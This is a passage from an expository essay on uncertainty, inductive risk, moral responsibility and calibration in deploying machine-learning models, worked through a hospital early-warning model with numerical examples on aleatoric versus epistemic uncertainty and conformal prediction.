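Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, but should report probabilities and leave decisions to the people who act on them. Scientists might be confident enough in a batch of polio vaccine to give it to monkeys but not to children, so they should not pronounce it safe. On this view, the developer reports the 3% probability, while the ward decides to use 5% as its threshold.

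Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 3% already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 3%. In the patient's case that hypothesis was false, and somebody had judged the evidence for it good enough. Heather Douglas (not the Douglas cited earlier on ethical risk) added in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists take inductive risks long before they announce a result. Toxicologists who set a strict standard for statistical significance get fewer false positives but more false negatives, and they can reduce both only with a better experiment. Officials who later use the findings never see many of these choices, so they cannot correct for them.

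In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) applies this to models that sort people into two classes. Training minimises a penalty for errors, and the data alone cannot determine how large the penalty for each kind of error should be. If the developer of the warning model penalised only misses, training would favour a model that raised the alarm for everybody, so she also has to decide how heavily to penalise false alarms.

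Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, dispute this argument. They contend that science can set its standards of evidence without social values, and that bringing those values in invites wishful thinking. They distinguish accepting a scientific claim from making a practical decision. Even if they are right about science, raising an alarm or launching a model is a practical decision, and Jeffrey too allowed values a role there. So the managers cannot avoid a value judgement by citing the developer's figures, and must either make it openly or leave it to whoever chose the settings. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that inductive risk also raises the standard for outside validation when a model's workings are opaque. A test adequate for a film recommender would then be too weak for a hospital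 alarm.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that when a model does harm that nobody predicted, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. But the makers of a machine that learns cannot, even in principle, predict its behaviour, so Matthias concluded that they cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. Society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

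His argument depends on the common view, also stated by the Council of Europe, that people deserve blame only if they had some control over an action and some intention in carrying it out. In the hospital group, the model misses 150 more patients a month than anyone expected. The developer can say she ran an honest test, the managers can say they relied on it, and the nurses can say they answered every alarm.

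Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. This practice includes asking people to explain themselves as well as blaming them. Königs (2022) argues that those who believe in the gap must say more about when it arises and why it should worry anyone. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, ask whether the problem is an old one in a new form, and trace it to how people think about responsibility rather than to the technology.

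Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "responsibility" for several things. Douglas and colleagues adopt the four responsibility gaps distinguished by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021). In the first, there may be nobody to blame. In the second, an individual may be unable to explain a decision to other people, and in the third, an official may be unable to explain it to the public. In the fourth, people may not know their obligations, or may be unable or unwilling to meet them. Unpredictability matters most for blame. A developer who cannot foresee a medical model's outputs still controls what precautions she takes, and she can still owe patients an account of what went wrong.

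Matthias also moves too quickly from the claim that a system's particular outputs are unpredictable to the claim that its general behaviour is. A dog owner cannot predict when his dog will bite, but he knows that dogs bite and can keep it on a lead. Similarly, the developer could have foreseen that her model might do worse in hospitals with older patients, even though she could not have named the patients it would miss.

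This does not close the responsibility gap completely, because everyone involved may have taken reasonable care and had no reason to expect the failure. In that case, perhaps no one is to blame, as sometimes happens with a new drug. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome, because delegating a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the burden of making it. That may comfort a doctor with one bed and two dying patients, but it is no reason to leave a faulty alarm uninvestigated, since people can find and fix the fault without anyone accepting blame for it. Whether anyone owes compensation is a separate, legal question.

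The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's later view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. If he is right, part of the problem is that some of those who could answer for a system are powerful enough to avoid doing so.

### Ignorance that does not excuse

Not knowing an action's likely effects is often a good excuse, and Douglas and colleagues include such knowledge among the conditions for blame. The managers did not know how badly the model would do, but that does not excuse them if they should have found out.

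*Culpable Ignorance* (1983), by the philosopher Holly Smith, discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyesight by giving it too much oxygen. He does not know of the danger, but he would have known if he had read his medical journal. Smith called an earlier failure like not reading the journal a "benighting act", because it leaves the person ignorant when he later has to act. The managers' benighting act would be launching the model without checking it on their own patients.

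Whether the managers had a duty to check depends on how hard checking would have been and what they could have learned. They could have discovered the problem without any new science, by running the model on old patient records. Each of the 20 hospitals has about 25 deteriorating patients a month, so two months of records from one hospital would include about 50. A model that worked as tested would catch about 40 of them, give or take three, but this one would catch about 25 if the hospital was typical.

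The manager described earlier put the model's chance of failure at 30%. The night rounds miss 200 patients a month. Replacing them with the model would impose a monthly burden equivalent to 150 missed patients if it works and 300 if it fails, for an expected burden of 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 300 = 195. With a reliable check, she could use the model if it works and keep the rounds if it doesn't, which would lower the expected burden to 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 200 = 165. The check is therefore worth the equivalent of 30 missed patients a month, and skipping it to save a few days of an analyst's time would be very hard to defend.

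The philosopher Gideon Rosen challenged this way of blaming people in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003). He argued that someone who acts from ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. If the earlier failing that left them ignorant also came from ignorance, the same condition applies to it, so they are to blame only if they knowingly did wrong at some point. Managers who sincerely believed that the developer's test was sufficient may never have knowingly done wrong.

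Rosen's argument may well excuse some of them, but not a manager who suspects a problem and avoids the check because a bad result would delay the contract, since she knows she ought to look. The argument also concerns blame for past conduct, and people can have a duty to check without being aware of it. Published warnings make ignorance harder to excuse. After the Michigan results of 2021, a hospital using Epic's original sepsis model had good reason to test it on its own patients. Some hospitals that kept the model may have tested it and found that it worked tolerably well, but those that never tested it had no such evidence to justify keeping it.

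### Precaution and the cost of delay

Under the version of the precautionary principle that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Hansson explains why policy may need a lower standard of proof than science. Scientists place the burden of proof on whoever claims that an effect exists, which keeps errors out of textbooks. But it would be neither rational nor morally defensible for a decision-maker to ignore every sign of danger that falls short of proof. He adds that scientists must still assess the evidence, so that misread data do not cause needless alarm.

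He also shows why finding no harm can be weak evidence of safety. If a chemical causes five cases of a liver cancer that otherwise almost never occurs, doctors will notice. If another chemical raises the number of lung cancers among 1,000 people from 100 to 105, ordinary variation will hide the increase, even though this chemical also causes five cases.

Delaying a model can also harm people. The night rounds miss 200 patients a month, and a good model could have warned staff about some of them. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), named after the engineering standard of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", includes this comparison in safety assessment. It weighs a new model's risk against its potential benefits and counts the risk of existing practice, which is never zero. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* similarly notes that wrongly trusting predictions can harm the people a policy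 is meant to help, while wrongly dismissing them can make the policy less effective.

The threshold formula also applies to the launch. Replacing the rounds with a model that fails would do the equivalent harm of 100 more missed patients a month, the difference between 300 and 200. Keeping the rounds when the model would have worked does the equivalent harm of 50 more, the difference between 200 and 150. The managers should therefore launch only if the chance of failure is below 50 / (50 + 100), or one third. Kaur proposes the same kind of rule for releasing AI models, in which the expected harm of an unsafe release must be no greater than that of needless delay.

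The manager's 30% is just under a third, so under the rule she should launch. But that figure was only her opinion, and if the true chance were 40%, she should not. Supporters of a launch must show that the chance of failure is below the threshold, using evidence from similar hospitals or the group's own records. If they accept Hansson's rule, they must also show that older patients would not be harmed for everyone else's benefit. People who want to wait have to count the patients missed on rounds, and show either that the chance of failure is above the threshold or that waiting will produce information that could change the decision.

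Average outcomes alone are not enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Hansson points out that minimising expected deaths makes sense for seat-belt rules, because good and bad luck even out over many accidents. Luck does not even out in a single, unusual decision, and switching on the same model in 20 hospitals is close to a decision of that kind. People can also disagree about the costs used in the calculation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power set limits on risk and found no good general guidance. Someone still has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on precautions, and what to do when all of these are uncertain.

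The managers could also keep the rounds and add the model, rather than replacing the rounds or rejecting the model. Its 950 false alarms would then be worth tolerating if it caught at least 50 of the 200 patients whom the nurses would miss. The managers could also try the model in a few hospitals first, though that raises its own questions about experimenting on people.

If they do wait, the benefit depends on whether somebody checks the model in the meantime. The manager estimates that keeping the rounds for two months during a check would do harm equivalent to missing 10 patients, but the knowledge gained would save 30 in every month that followed. If they waited without checking, the harm would be equivalent to missing five patients a month, and they would learn nothing.

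## How the sources of uncertainty are categorised

To decide what evidence to collect, the hospital managers need to know what kind of uncertainty they have. Researchers have sorted uncertainty by topic, by whether more data would reduce it, and by where it arises.

### Sorting by topic

Guan and colleagues, who named technological uncertainty as a main source of ethical risk, sorted statements about the ethics of AI by topic. They gathered articles, news reports and online opinion in Chinese and English, and labelled the statements in a random two thirds of the texts. For example, they labelled a statement about people introducing bias into an algorithm's decisions "human-caused discrimination". They merged similar labels into 126 concepts, then grouped these into 22 categories and the categories into seven main ones: algorithm risk, data risk, technology risk, social risk, management risk,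 decision risk and risk management. The remaining third of the texts fitted the same categories, so the researchers added no more.

"Technical uncertainty", one of the 126 concepts, is classed under technical defects, along with technical immaturity and the "black box", a model whose workings people cannot inspect. "Unpredictability of algorithm results" is much the same problem but is classed under algorithm risk. Classing uncertainty as a defect is also misleading, because a system can behave unexpectedly without having a defect. The hospital group's warning model, for example, does exactly what its developer built it to do.

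Guan and colleagues report that technical risks make up 36.5% of their "first-level nodes", management risks 39.6% and risk management 23.9%, and they conclude that technology and management deserve equal attention. The percentages are close to 46, 50 and 30 out of 126, so they are probably shares of a count of concepts, in which "life safety" and "smart home" each count as one. They do not measure how often anything goes wrong or how much harm it does.

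Guan and colleagues also simulated how the risks affect one another over six months. Social risk kept growing without governance but eventually fell with it. They had no measurements, so they assigned values based on how other publications described the risks, and adjusted the formulas until the results seemed more realistic. Their equations also subtract the degree of risk management directly from technical defects and data leakage, so the simulation was almost certain to show that governance reduces risk.

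Some of its values are impossible. The degree of risk management starts at 1, and the published equations for the governed version then give:

- incident rate of technical defects: 1 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.1
- rate of technical defects: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0955, where 0.01 is the assumed rate of employee accidents
- data leakage: 0.0955 − 1 = −0.90

Leakage cannot be negative. Guan and colleagues also write that agreement among decision-makers lowers the risk of unclear liability, but another equation calculates this risk as 0.2 times the level of agreement, so more agreement raises the calculated risk.

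They acknowledge that they may have collected too few texts, that published texts cover only known risks, and that they did not compare the simulation with real events. Their list is still a useful reminder to look at management as well as technology. But it does not establish which risks matter most or whether governance works, nor does it help the hospital managers decide what evidence to collect.

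### Chance and missing knowledge

The most widely used scheme divides uncertainty by whether evidence could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that more data of the same kind would not remove, such as which of two similar patients happens to get worse. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more or better evidence could reduce it. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), the terms passed from general modelling into machine learning, where Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) is a standard introduction.

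There is a formula for splitting uncertainty into these two parts. Let Y be 1 if the model misses a particular deteriorating patient and 0 if it catches her. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown about the model, and p for the chance of a miss once θ is known. The version based on variance, which *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) sets out for predictions in general, is:

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

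The average E and the variance Var(p) are taken over the possible values of θ. The first term is the aleatoric part, the chance variation that would remain if θ were known. The second is the epistemic part, which measures how much p depends on θ.

The hospital manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the model misses 20% of deteriorating patients and a 30% chance that it misses 50%. For one patient, this gives:

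- aleatoric part: 0.7 × (0.2 × 0.8) + 0.3 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.187
- epistemic part: 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.019
- total: 0.206

Only about 9% of the manager's uncertainty about a single patient is epistemic, but the share rises to 98% for the number of misses among the month's 500 deteriorating patients. For that total, the aleatoric part of the variance is 500 × 0.187, or about 94, and the epistemic part is 0.7 × 0.3 × (250 − 100)² = 4,725. Chance differences between patients partly cancel out over the group, but a wrong belief about the miss rate affects the whole total. The uncertainty in the manager's decisions about the group therefore comes mostly from her own lack of knowledge, whereas a nurse at the bedside is dealing mostly with chance.

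Suppose she runs the model on the records of 50 deteriorating patients from one typical hospital, and it catches 25. The probability that the model works as tested falls from 70% to about 0.003%, and the epistemic part for the month falls from 4,725 to less than 1. The aleatoric part rises to 125, because outcomes vary more when the chance of a miss is 50% than when it is 20%.

Many researchers use entropy instead of variance. For an event with probability p, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), measured in bits. It is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin. Total entropy is the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. The aleatoric part is the average entropy that would remain if θ were known. The epistemic part is the mutual information, which is the expected reduction in entropy from learning θ. For the single patient, the total of 0.87 bits consists of 0.81 aleatoric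 and 0.06 epistemic.

The amounts of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depend on which measurements the model uses. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two groups of cases that overlap on one measurement but separate when a second is added. The second measurement lowers the aleatoric uncertainty because the groups no longer overlap, but it raises the epistemic uncertainty because many combinations of the two measurements have no data. The same could happen if the warning model received each patient's list of medicines. A pulse of 90 would be less ambiguous, but some combinations of drugs would be missing from the model's training data.

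Epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could in principle reduce, may still persist. Touzet and colleagues class most of the uncertainty about advanced AI as epistemic, yet expect it to last as long as developers build models in the current way.

### Doubt about the framing

A third kind of uncertainty, framing uncertainty, is doubt about whether the right variables, categories and outcomes are being considered. The manager's calculation covers two possibilities, that the model works as tested and that it catches half of the patients. She did not think of a third, that nurses might watch patients less closely once they have the model, so her calculation leaves it out.

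Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for possibilities that an analysis leaves out. He argues that these possibilities do not widen the margin of error, because the margin covers only what the analyst included. He borrows an old philosophical example of a turkey that is fed every morning. Each meal makes the turkey more confident that it will be fed again, so its confidence is highest just before it is slaughtered for a holiday. The turkey has drawn the correct conclusion from its data, but it has no concept of a holiday. Fauriat discloses that a language model wrote the article's prose, and he credits most of the underlying ideas to earlier writers, including Knight.

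The developers of the original Epic sepsis model identified sepsis from billing codes. A million more records labelled in the same way would have given them a more precise estimate of which patients received those codes, but would not have corrected the mismatch between the codes and actual sepsis.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate kind. Kutej and Rass (2026) discuss "ignorance", meaning that people do not know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms, in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, a review of risk-assessment methods. Some writers treat ignorance as an extreme form of epistemic uncertainty, which is reasonable because it is also a lack of knowledge. Kutej and Rass keep it separate because many methods assume that people know at least enough to state a range or a probability. The managers have a good practical reason to separate the two as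 well, because they can calculate the value of checking a catch rate they doubt, but not the value of discovering a problem that nobody has imagined.

In *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando add uncertainty about the domain to the aleatoric and epistemic kinds. They argue that any meaningful analysis of a safety-critical system must account for all three.

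### Sorting by origin and stage

Another approach categorises uncertainty by where it enters a system. Kläs and Vollmer distinguish three origins: how well the model fits, how good the data are, and whether people are using the model outside its intended scope. This makes it easier to assign work. In the hospital group, the developer can improve the fit, ward staff can check for loose sensors that send false pulse readings, and the managers can compare their patients with those in the developer's test. The low catch rate would be a scope problem, so the managers would be responsible for looking for it, with information from the developer.

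*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) further divides epistemic uncertainty into four parts. The first comes from training, which may not find the best possible model. The second comes from the particular sample of data, since a different sample would have produced a different model. Ideal training and unlimited data would remove both of these, but not the third, model bias, which arises when the chosen type of model cannot represent the real pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. The fourth is doubt about whether new cases come from the same source as the training data, which covers the kinds of distribution shift described earlier.

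Lee and colleagues arrange six types of uncertainty along the life cycle of a system, from collecting data to learning from the results of its decisions. Four are "global", meaning they affect the whole model, and organisations can address them through data collection and the design of their institutions. The other two are "local", meaning they affect individuals or subgroups, and call for monitoring or exploration once the system is in use. Exploration means sometimes making a decision in order to learn from it, such as lending to an applicant when the model's prediction is uncertain.

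The life cycle matters because some uncertainty comes from the system's own decisions, such as a bank's decisions to turn down loans. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that exploring more where uncertainty was high could improve measures of fairness at no overall cost to the lender. They also warn that exploration makes decisions about people partly random, so similar applicants could receive different answers, which may be illegal in some settings.

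### Systems of several agents

Language models complicate these schemes because they can get missing information. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about chest pain without giving her age. Given only what she has written, no further training would remove the uncertainty about her diagnosis, so it looks aleatoric. But the chatbot could reduce that uncertainty by asking her age. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment* that the two-way split is too limited for agents that interact with users.

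In 2026, Zhang, Yue and He, in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, proposed a scheme for systems in which several language-model agents work together. Their example is a system that interprets ultrasound scans of the heart. They divide what people do not know into four groups:

- Model uncertainty includes agents that give the same information different meanings. A general triage agent might treat a heart rate of 140 as an emergency, while a paediatric agent treats it as normal for a newborn.
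- Data uncertainty includes gaps that the agents themselves create, as when one summarises a patient's record for another and leaves out something important.
- Inferential uncertainty concerns the conclusion and how far to trust the stated confidence in it. A figure of 95% from a model trained on adults may be unreliable for a child.
- Interpretational uncertainty arises afterwards, when a cardiologist and an agent draw different conclusions from one report.

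They also include uncertainty that they consider irreducible because it lies in the world. They call this "ontological", a word Fauriat uses in a different sense. This uncertainty includes physical noise in the scans, changes to the system's structure while it runs, and the way doctors and agents influence one another.

The scheme covers problems that testing each agent alone would miss, such as the disagreement over the newborn's heart rate. Its "irreducible" group is less convincing because its examples include software updates, and a hospital could remove much of that uncertainty by refusing updates until someone has tested them. Zhang and colleagues tried the approach on a real heart-scan system, but they describe the wider framework as a vision, and a test on one system cannot show whether the categories suit others.

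### The dispute over the two-way split

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups of researchers argued that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty cannot be cleanly separated, partly because researchers define the terms in conflicting ways. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives an example in which the data have ruled out all but two models. One model gives an event a probability of 0, and the other gives it a probability of 1. Epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means the number of models remaining.

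Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that more training data would remove, and it is usually measured by mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition and this measure conflict. Suppose there are two kinds of patient, A and B, and a developer has data only on A. Outcomes for A are like fair coin flips. All B patients have the same outcome, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A single B patient would reveal that outcome, but more data on A never will. Mutual information classes all the uncertainty about B as epistemic, but under the usual definition none of it is, because more of the same training data would not remove it.

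Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. The managers' doubt could well be of the second kind. If the model fails because of a heart drug that none of the developer's patients take, another 100,000 of the developer's records will not reveal the problem, but 50 of the group's own might. Having a few relevant cases in the training data does not help much either. In a version of Young's example with some randomness in B's outcomes, if one case in 1,000 is of type B, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 500 cases.

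Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to tell apart in practice. The ICLR Blogposts article reports a study of 12 estimation methods in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999. At a correlation of 1, both estimates would rank all cases in the same order, so one of them would add nothing to the ranking.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that one cause is arithmetic. Developers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several copies of a model and measuring how much they disagree. Suppose two copies give a patient an average risk of 90%. Their estimates can differ by at most 20 points, with one at 80% and the other at 100%, because no probability exceeds 100%. The epistemic part is then at most 0.11 of the total 0.47 bits, no matter how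 little anyone knows about such patients. With ten copies, nine could give 100% and one 0%, and the whole 0.47 bits would be epistemic. Christensen and colleagues found that using more copies reduces the problem.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the two terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are not enough. Researchers use them for at least four things: how uncertain a model's predictions are, how much that uncertainty would change with more data, how accurate the predictions are, and how much the data vary. These don't always match, since a model can be certain of a wrong prediction.

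They propose starting from the decision instead, and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available choice. For the warning model, suppose again that a false alarm carries a loss of 1 unit and a miss a loss of 19. For a patient with a 5% risk, sounding the alarm and staying silent both have an expected loss of 0.95. For a patient with a 50% risk, sounding the alarm is the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.5. By this measure, the patient at 5% is the more uncertain case, whereas variance and entropy are both highest at 50%. This measure suits the ward better, because staff don't need help deciding whether to check a patient with a 50% risk of deteriorating.

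Defenders of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty reply that the fault lies with particular formulas. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) attributes this view to Sale and colleagues, who hold that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a stated set-up. If the set-up allows new measurements, uncertainty that was aleatoric may become epistemic without contradiction.

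Some experiments also support the split. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a model that estimates the two parts separately instead of splitting one total. On a dataset that recorded disagreement between human labellers, the aleatoric estimate correlated with that disagreement at 0.78, while the epistemic estimate was associated with the model's errors. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared estimates with known values on a large collection of photographs. The known aleatoric uncertainty and the models' epistemic uncertainty were correlated, but much less strongly than the estimates were with each other. Some of the overlap therefore comes from the estimation methods, and better methods might remove that part.

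Alamri and colleagues take a middle position. They accept both terms, provided that people state which resource could change: data, computing or model size. They tested this on an artificial problem where they knew the true probabilities. Very small neural networks were more uncertain than they should have been, and more data did not correct this. The excess uncertainty would count as aleatoric under the usual definition, but it disappeared when the researchers made the networks larger. In another test, a model trained on little data was overconfident, and more data made it both less certain and more accurate, so a fall in uncertainty does not prove that a model has improved.

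Both sides accept that what counts as reducible depends on what people are able to change. The split is useful to the managers as a question about what they could collect or alter, but a single figure for "epistemic uncertainty" from a developer deserves suspicion. It may mean only that several copies of the model agree, and copies trained on the same hospitals can all be wrong about a new one. Each kind of uncertainty calls for different evidence, and for a different precaution while that evidence is missing:

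| Kind of uncertainty | Evidence that would reduce it | Practice that can contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric: chance differences between similar patients | None of the same kind, though a new measurement might help | Spare staff and backup checks |
| Epistemic: too few records of a familiar kind of patient | More records from the same source | Publish margins of error and pass doubtful cases to a nurse |
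| Epistemic: no records from the place of use | Records from the hospitals that will use the model | Test locally, then start with a few hospitals |
| Model bias: a model too simple for the real pattern | Comparison with other types of model | Keep a second, independent method of detection |
| Data quality: faulty or missing measurements | Checks of sensors and records | Reject implausible readings and alert staff |
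| Feedback: the system's decisions hide some outcomes | Outcomes for people the system would normally pass over | Check a random sample of patients without alarms |
| Interaction: agents and staff affect one another | Trials of the whole system with its real users | Limit what agents may do alone, and monitor the results |
| Framing: the wrong variables, categories or outcomes | Outside review, incident reports and views from ward staff | Keep older safeguards running and be ready to switch the model off |

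## Measuring doubt in single decisions and passing cases to people

A catch rate of 80% describes a model's performance over many patients, so it does not help a nurse decide how much to trust the output for the patient in front of her. If the model also gave a reliable measure of doubt for each case, the hospital could send the doubtful cases to her and act on the model's output for the rest.

### Calibrated probabilities

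Most models already produce a score that looks like a probability. The score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 20% of patients with a score of 20% deteriorate. The AUC measures only how well the scores rank patients, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) gives the example of a model with an AUC of 0.97 that assigns a 65% risk to patients whose true rate is near 20%.

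The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Developers sort cases into bins by score and measure the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed frequency:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average score in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. Suppose the warning model gives every patient with an alarm a score of 30% and everyone else 1.2%, matching the developer's test. In the new hospitals, 250 of the 1,200 patients with alarms (21%) and 250 of the other 8,800 (2.8%) deteriorate. The ECE is 0.12 × 0.09 + 0.88 × 0.016, or about 0.025.

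This model's average error is only 2.5 percentage points, but it misses 150 more patients a month than the managers expected. Patients without an alarm have more than twice the risk that the screen shows. The ECE is low despite this because most patients are well and their scores are nearly right. A model that gave every patient a 5% risk would have an ECE of 0, but it would be useless for telling sick patients from well ones.

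Developers can correct poor calibration after training, using cases they held back. One method, temperature scaling, divides a neural network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks are often overconfident and that temperature scaling works well on data like the training data. Other methods fit a curve that maps scores to observed frequencies, and a poorly chosen curve can make calibration worse. In a test on 61 kidney patients, Eniolade reduced one model's expected calibration error from 0.345 to 0.022 with a rising step function, while an S-shaped curve raised another model's from 0.031 to 0.307.

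### Disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

A second measure of doubt is the disagreement among several trained copies of a model, called an ensemble. A version that needs less computation, called dropout, runs one network many times, switching off random parts each time. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) counts such estimates as reliable only if they do well on several criteria, including calibration, sensitivity to shifts in the data and whether high doubt identifies the hard cases.

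Because the copies can all be wrong at once, some developers add a detector that compares each new case with the training data and flags cases that differ greatly from it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) describes a network designed to represent gaps in its knowledge, which was used to classify handwritten digits. Its measured uncertainty about a "3" stayed low while the digit was within 30 degrees of upright and rose when it was rotated further.

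Unfamiliar patients are harder to detect than unfamiliar digits. *Trust Issues* (2020) concluded that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect such patients in tabular medical data. One reason is that their data can look ordinary. In the warning model's case, a detector would miss the two most likely causes of the low catch rate. A pulse of 90 is an ordinary number, so a detector that receives no list of medicines would not flag it in a patient on beta blockers. It would not flag an 80-year-old either, because a quarter of the deteriorating patients in the developer's hospitals were 75 or older.

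### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible outcomes with a guaranteed error rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it over decades, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts. The method assumes nothing about the model and, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), little about the data.

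Suppose a developer will accept a 10% error rate and has 99 calibration cases that she did not use in training. She scores how badly the model's output fitted what happened in each case, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true outcome. If the model gave a patient a 30% risk of deteriorating and the patient did deteriorate, the score is 0.7. She then takes the 90th smallest score, because (1 − 0.1) × (99 + 1) = 90.

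Say that the 90th smallest score is 0.7. For each new patient, the set then contains every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%:

- With a risk of 10%, the set is "stays stable".
- With a risk of 40%, the set contains both outcomes, so the case is doubtful.
- With a risk of 85%, the set is "deteriorates".

The guarantee is that the set contains the true outcome with a probability of at least 90%:

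P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

C(X) is the set for input X, Y is the true outcome and α is the accepted error rate. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) explains the reasoning. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the true outcome is in the set. The 90% chance holds even for a bad model, but its sets will often contain both outcomes and so be of no use to the nurse.

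The 90% is an average over all patients, so it can mislead when one outcome is rare. In the hospital group, 95% of patients stay stable. A system that produced the set "stays stable" for everyone would be right for 95% of them and meet the target, but it would miss all 500 patients who deteriorate. The developer can avoid this by using 99 patients who deteriorated as her calibration cases, so that the 90% applies to patients who deteriorate. She still cannot promise 90% for each individual, because mathematicians have proved that no useful method can do so without further assumptions.

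The argument about ranks requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that the 100 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. Cases from a different hospital may not be. Suppose the developer has calibrated on deteriorating patients, and her sets are right for 96% of those under 75 and 72% of those who are older. Three quarters of her patients are under 75, so her sets are right for 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 90% overall. If only a quarter of the new group are under 75, the total falls to 0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.72 = 78%, and she cannot tell from the new outputs that the guarantee no longer holds.

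The same thing happens with real data. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee held on familiar medical images but failed on images from a different setting, and also when the researchers changed only how common each diagnosis was. They note that users can recalibrate with representative cases from each new place. The 20 hospitals together see 99 deteriorating patients in about six days, so collecting the data would not take long. But recalibrating would not improve the model, and reaching 90% might require far more false alarms.

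### Language models

A user can ask a language model how likely its answer is to be correct, as a percentage. The model generates that percentage in the same way as the rest of its text, so someone has to compare many answers marked "90% sure" with the facts to find out whether nine out of ten are right. Yang and colleagues list false statements made with high confidence among the main problems of large models.

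Another method is to put the same question to the model several times and count how many answers have the same meaning. If seven out of ten answers name pneumonia and three name heart failure, the agreement is 70%. This method misses errors that the model makes every time, and ten answers take about ten times as much computing as one.

Whichever measure of doubt a company uses, it must choose the level at which the model declines to answer. Dobriban shows how to do this with the conformal method. The company computes the doubt for 99 typical questions, takes the 90th smallest value and declines any new question with a higher value. This guarantees that the model will decline no more than 10% of future questions. It limits the workload of whoever handles the declined questions, but not the errors in the model's answers to the rest. If new questions are harder than the original 99, the share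 declined can rise well above 10%. In 2025, Dobriban described such techniques as mainly at the research stage and not usually part of mainstream products.

Results from 2026 are more encouraging for small changes of subject. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a method for keeping a model's confidence tied to its uncertainty early in training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on easy school science questions and report that it stayed calibrated on harder science questions and on common-sense ones. All the tests were multiple-choice, where a probability for each option is easy to read off, so the result may not apply to a long answer about a patient's symptoms.

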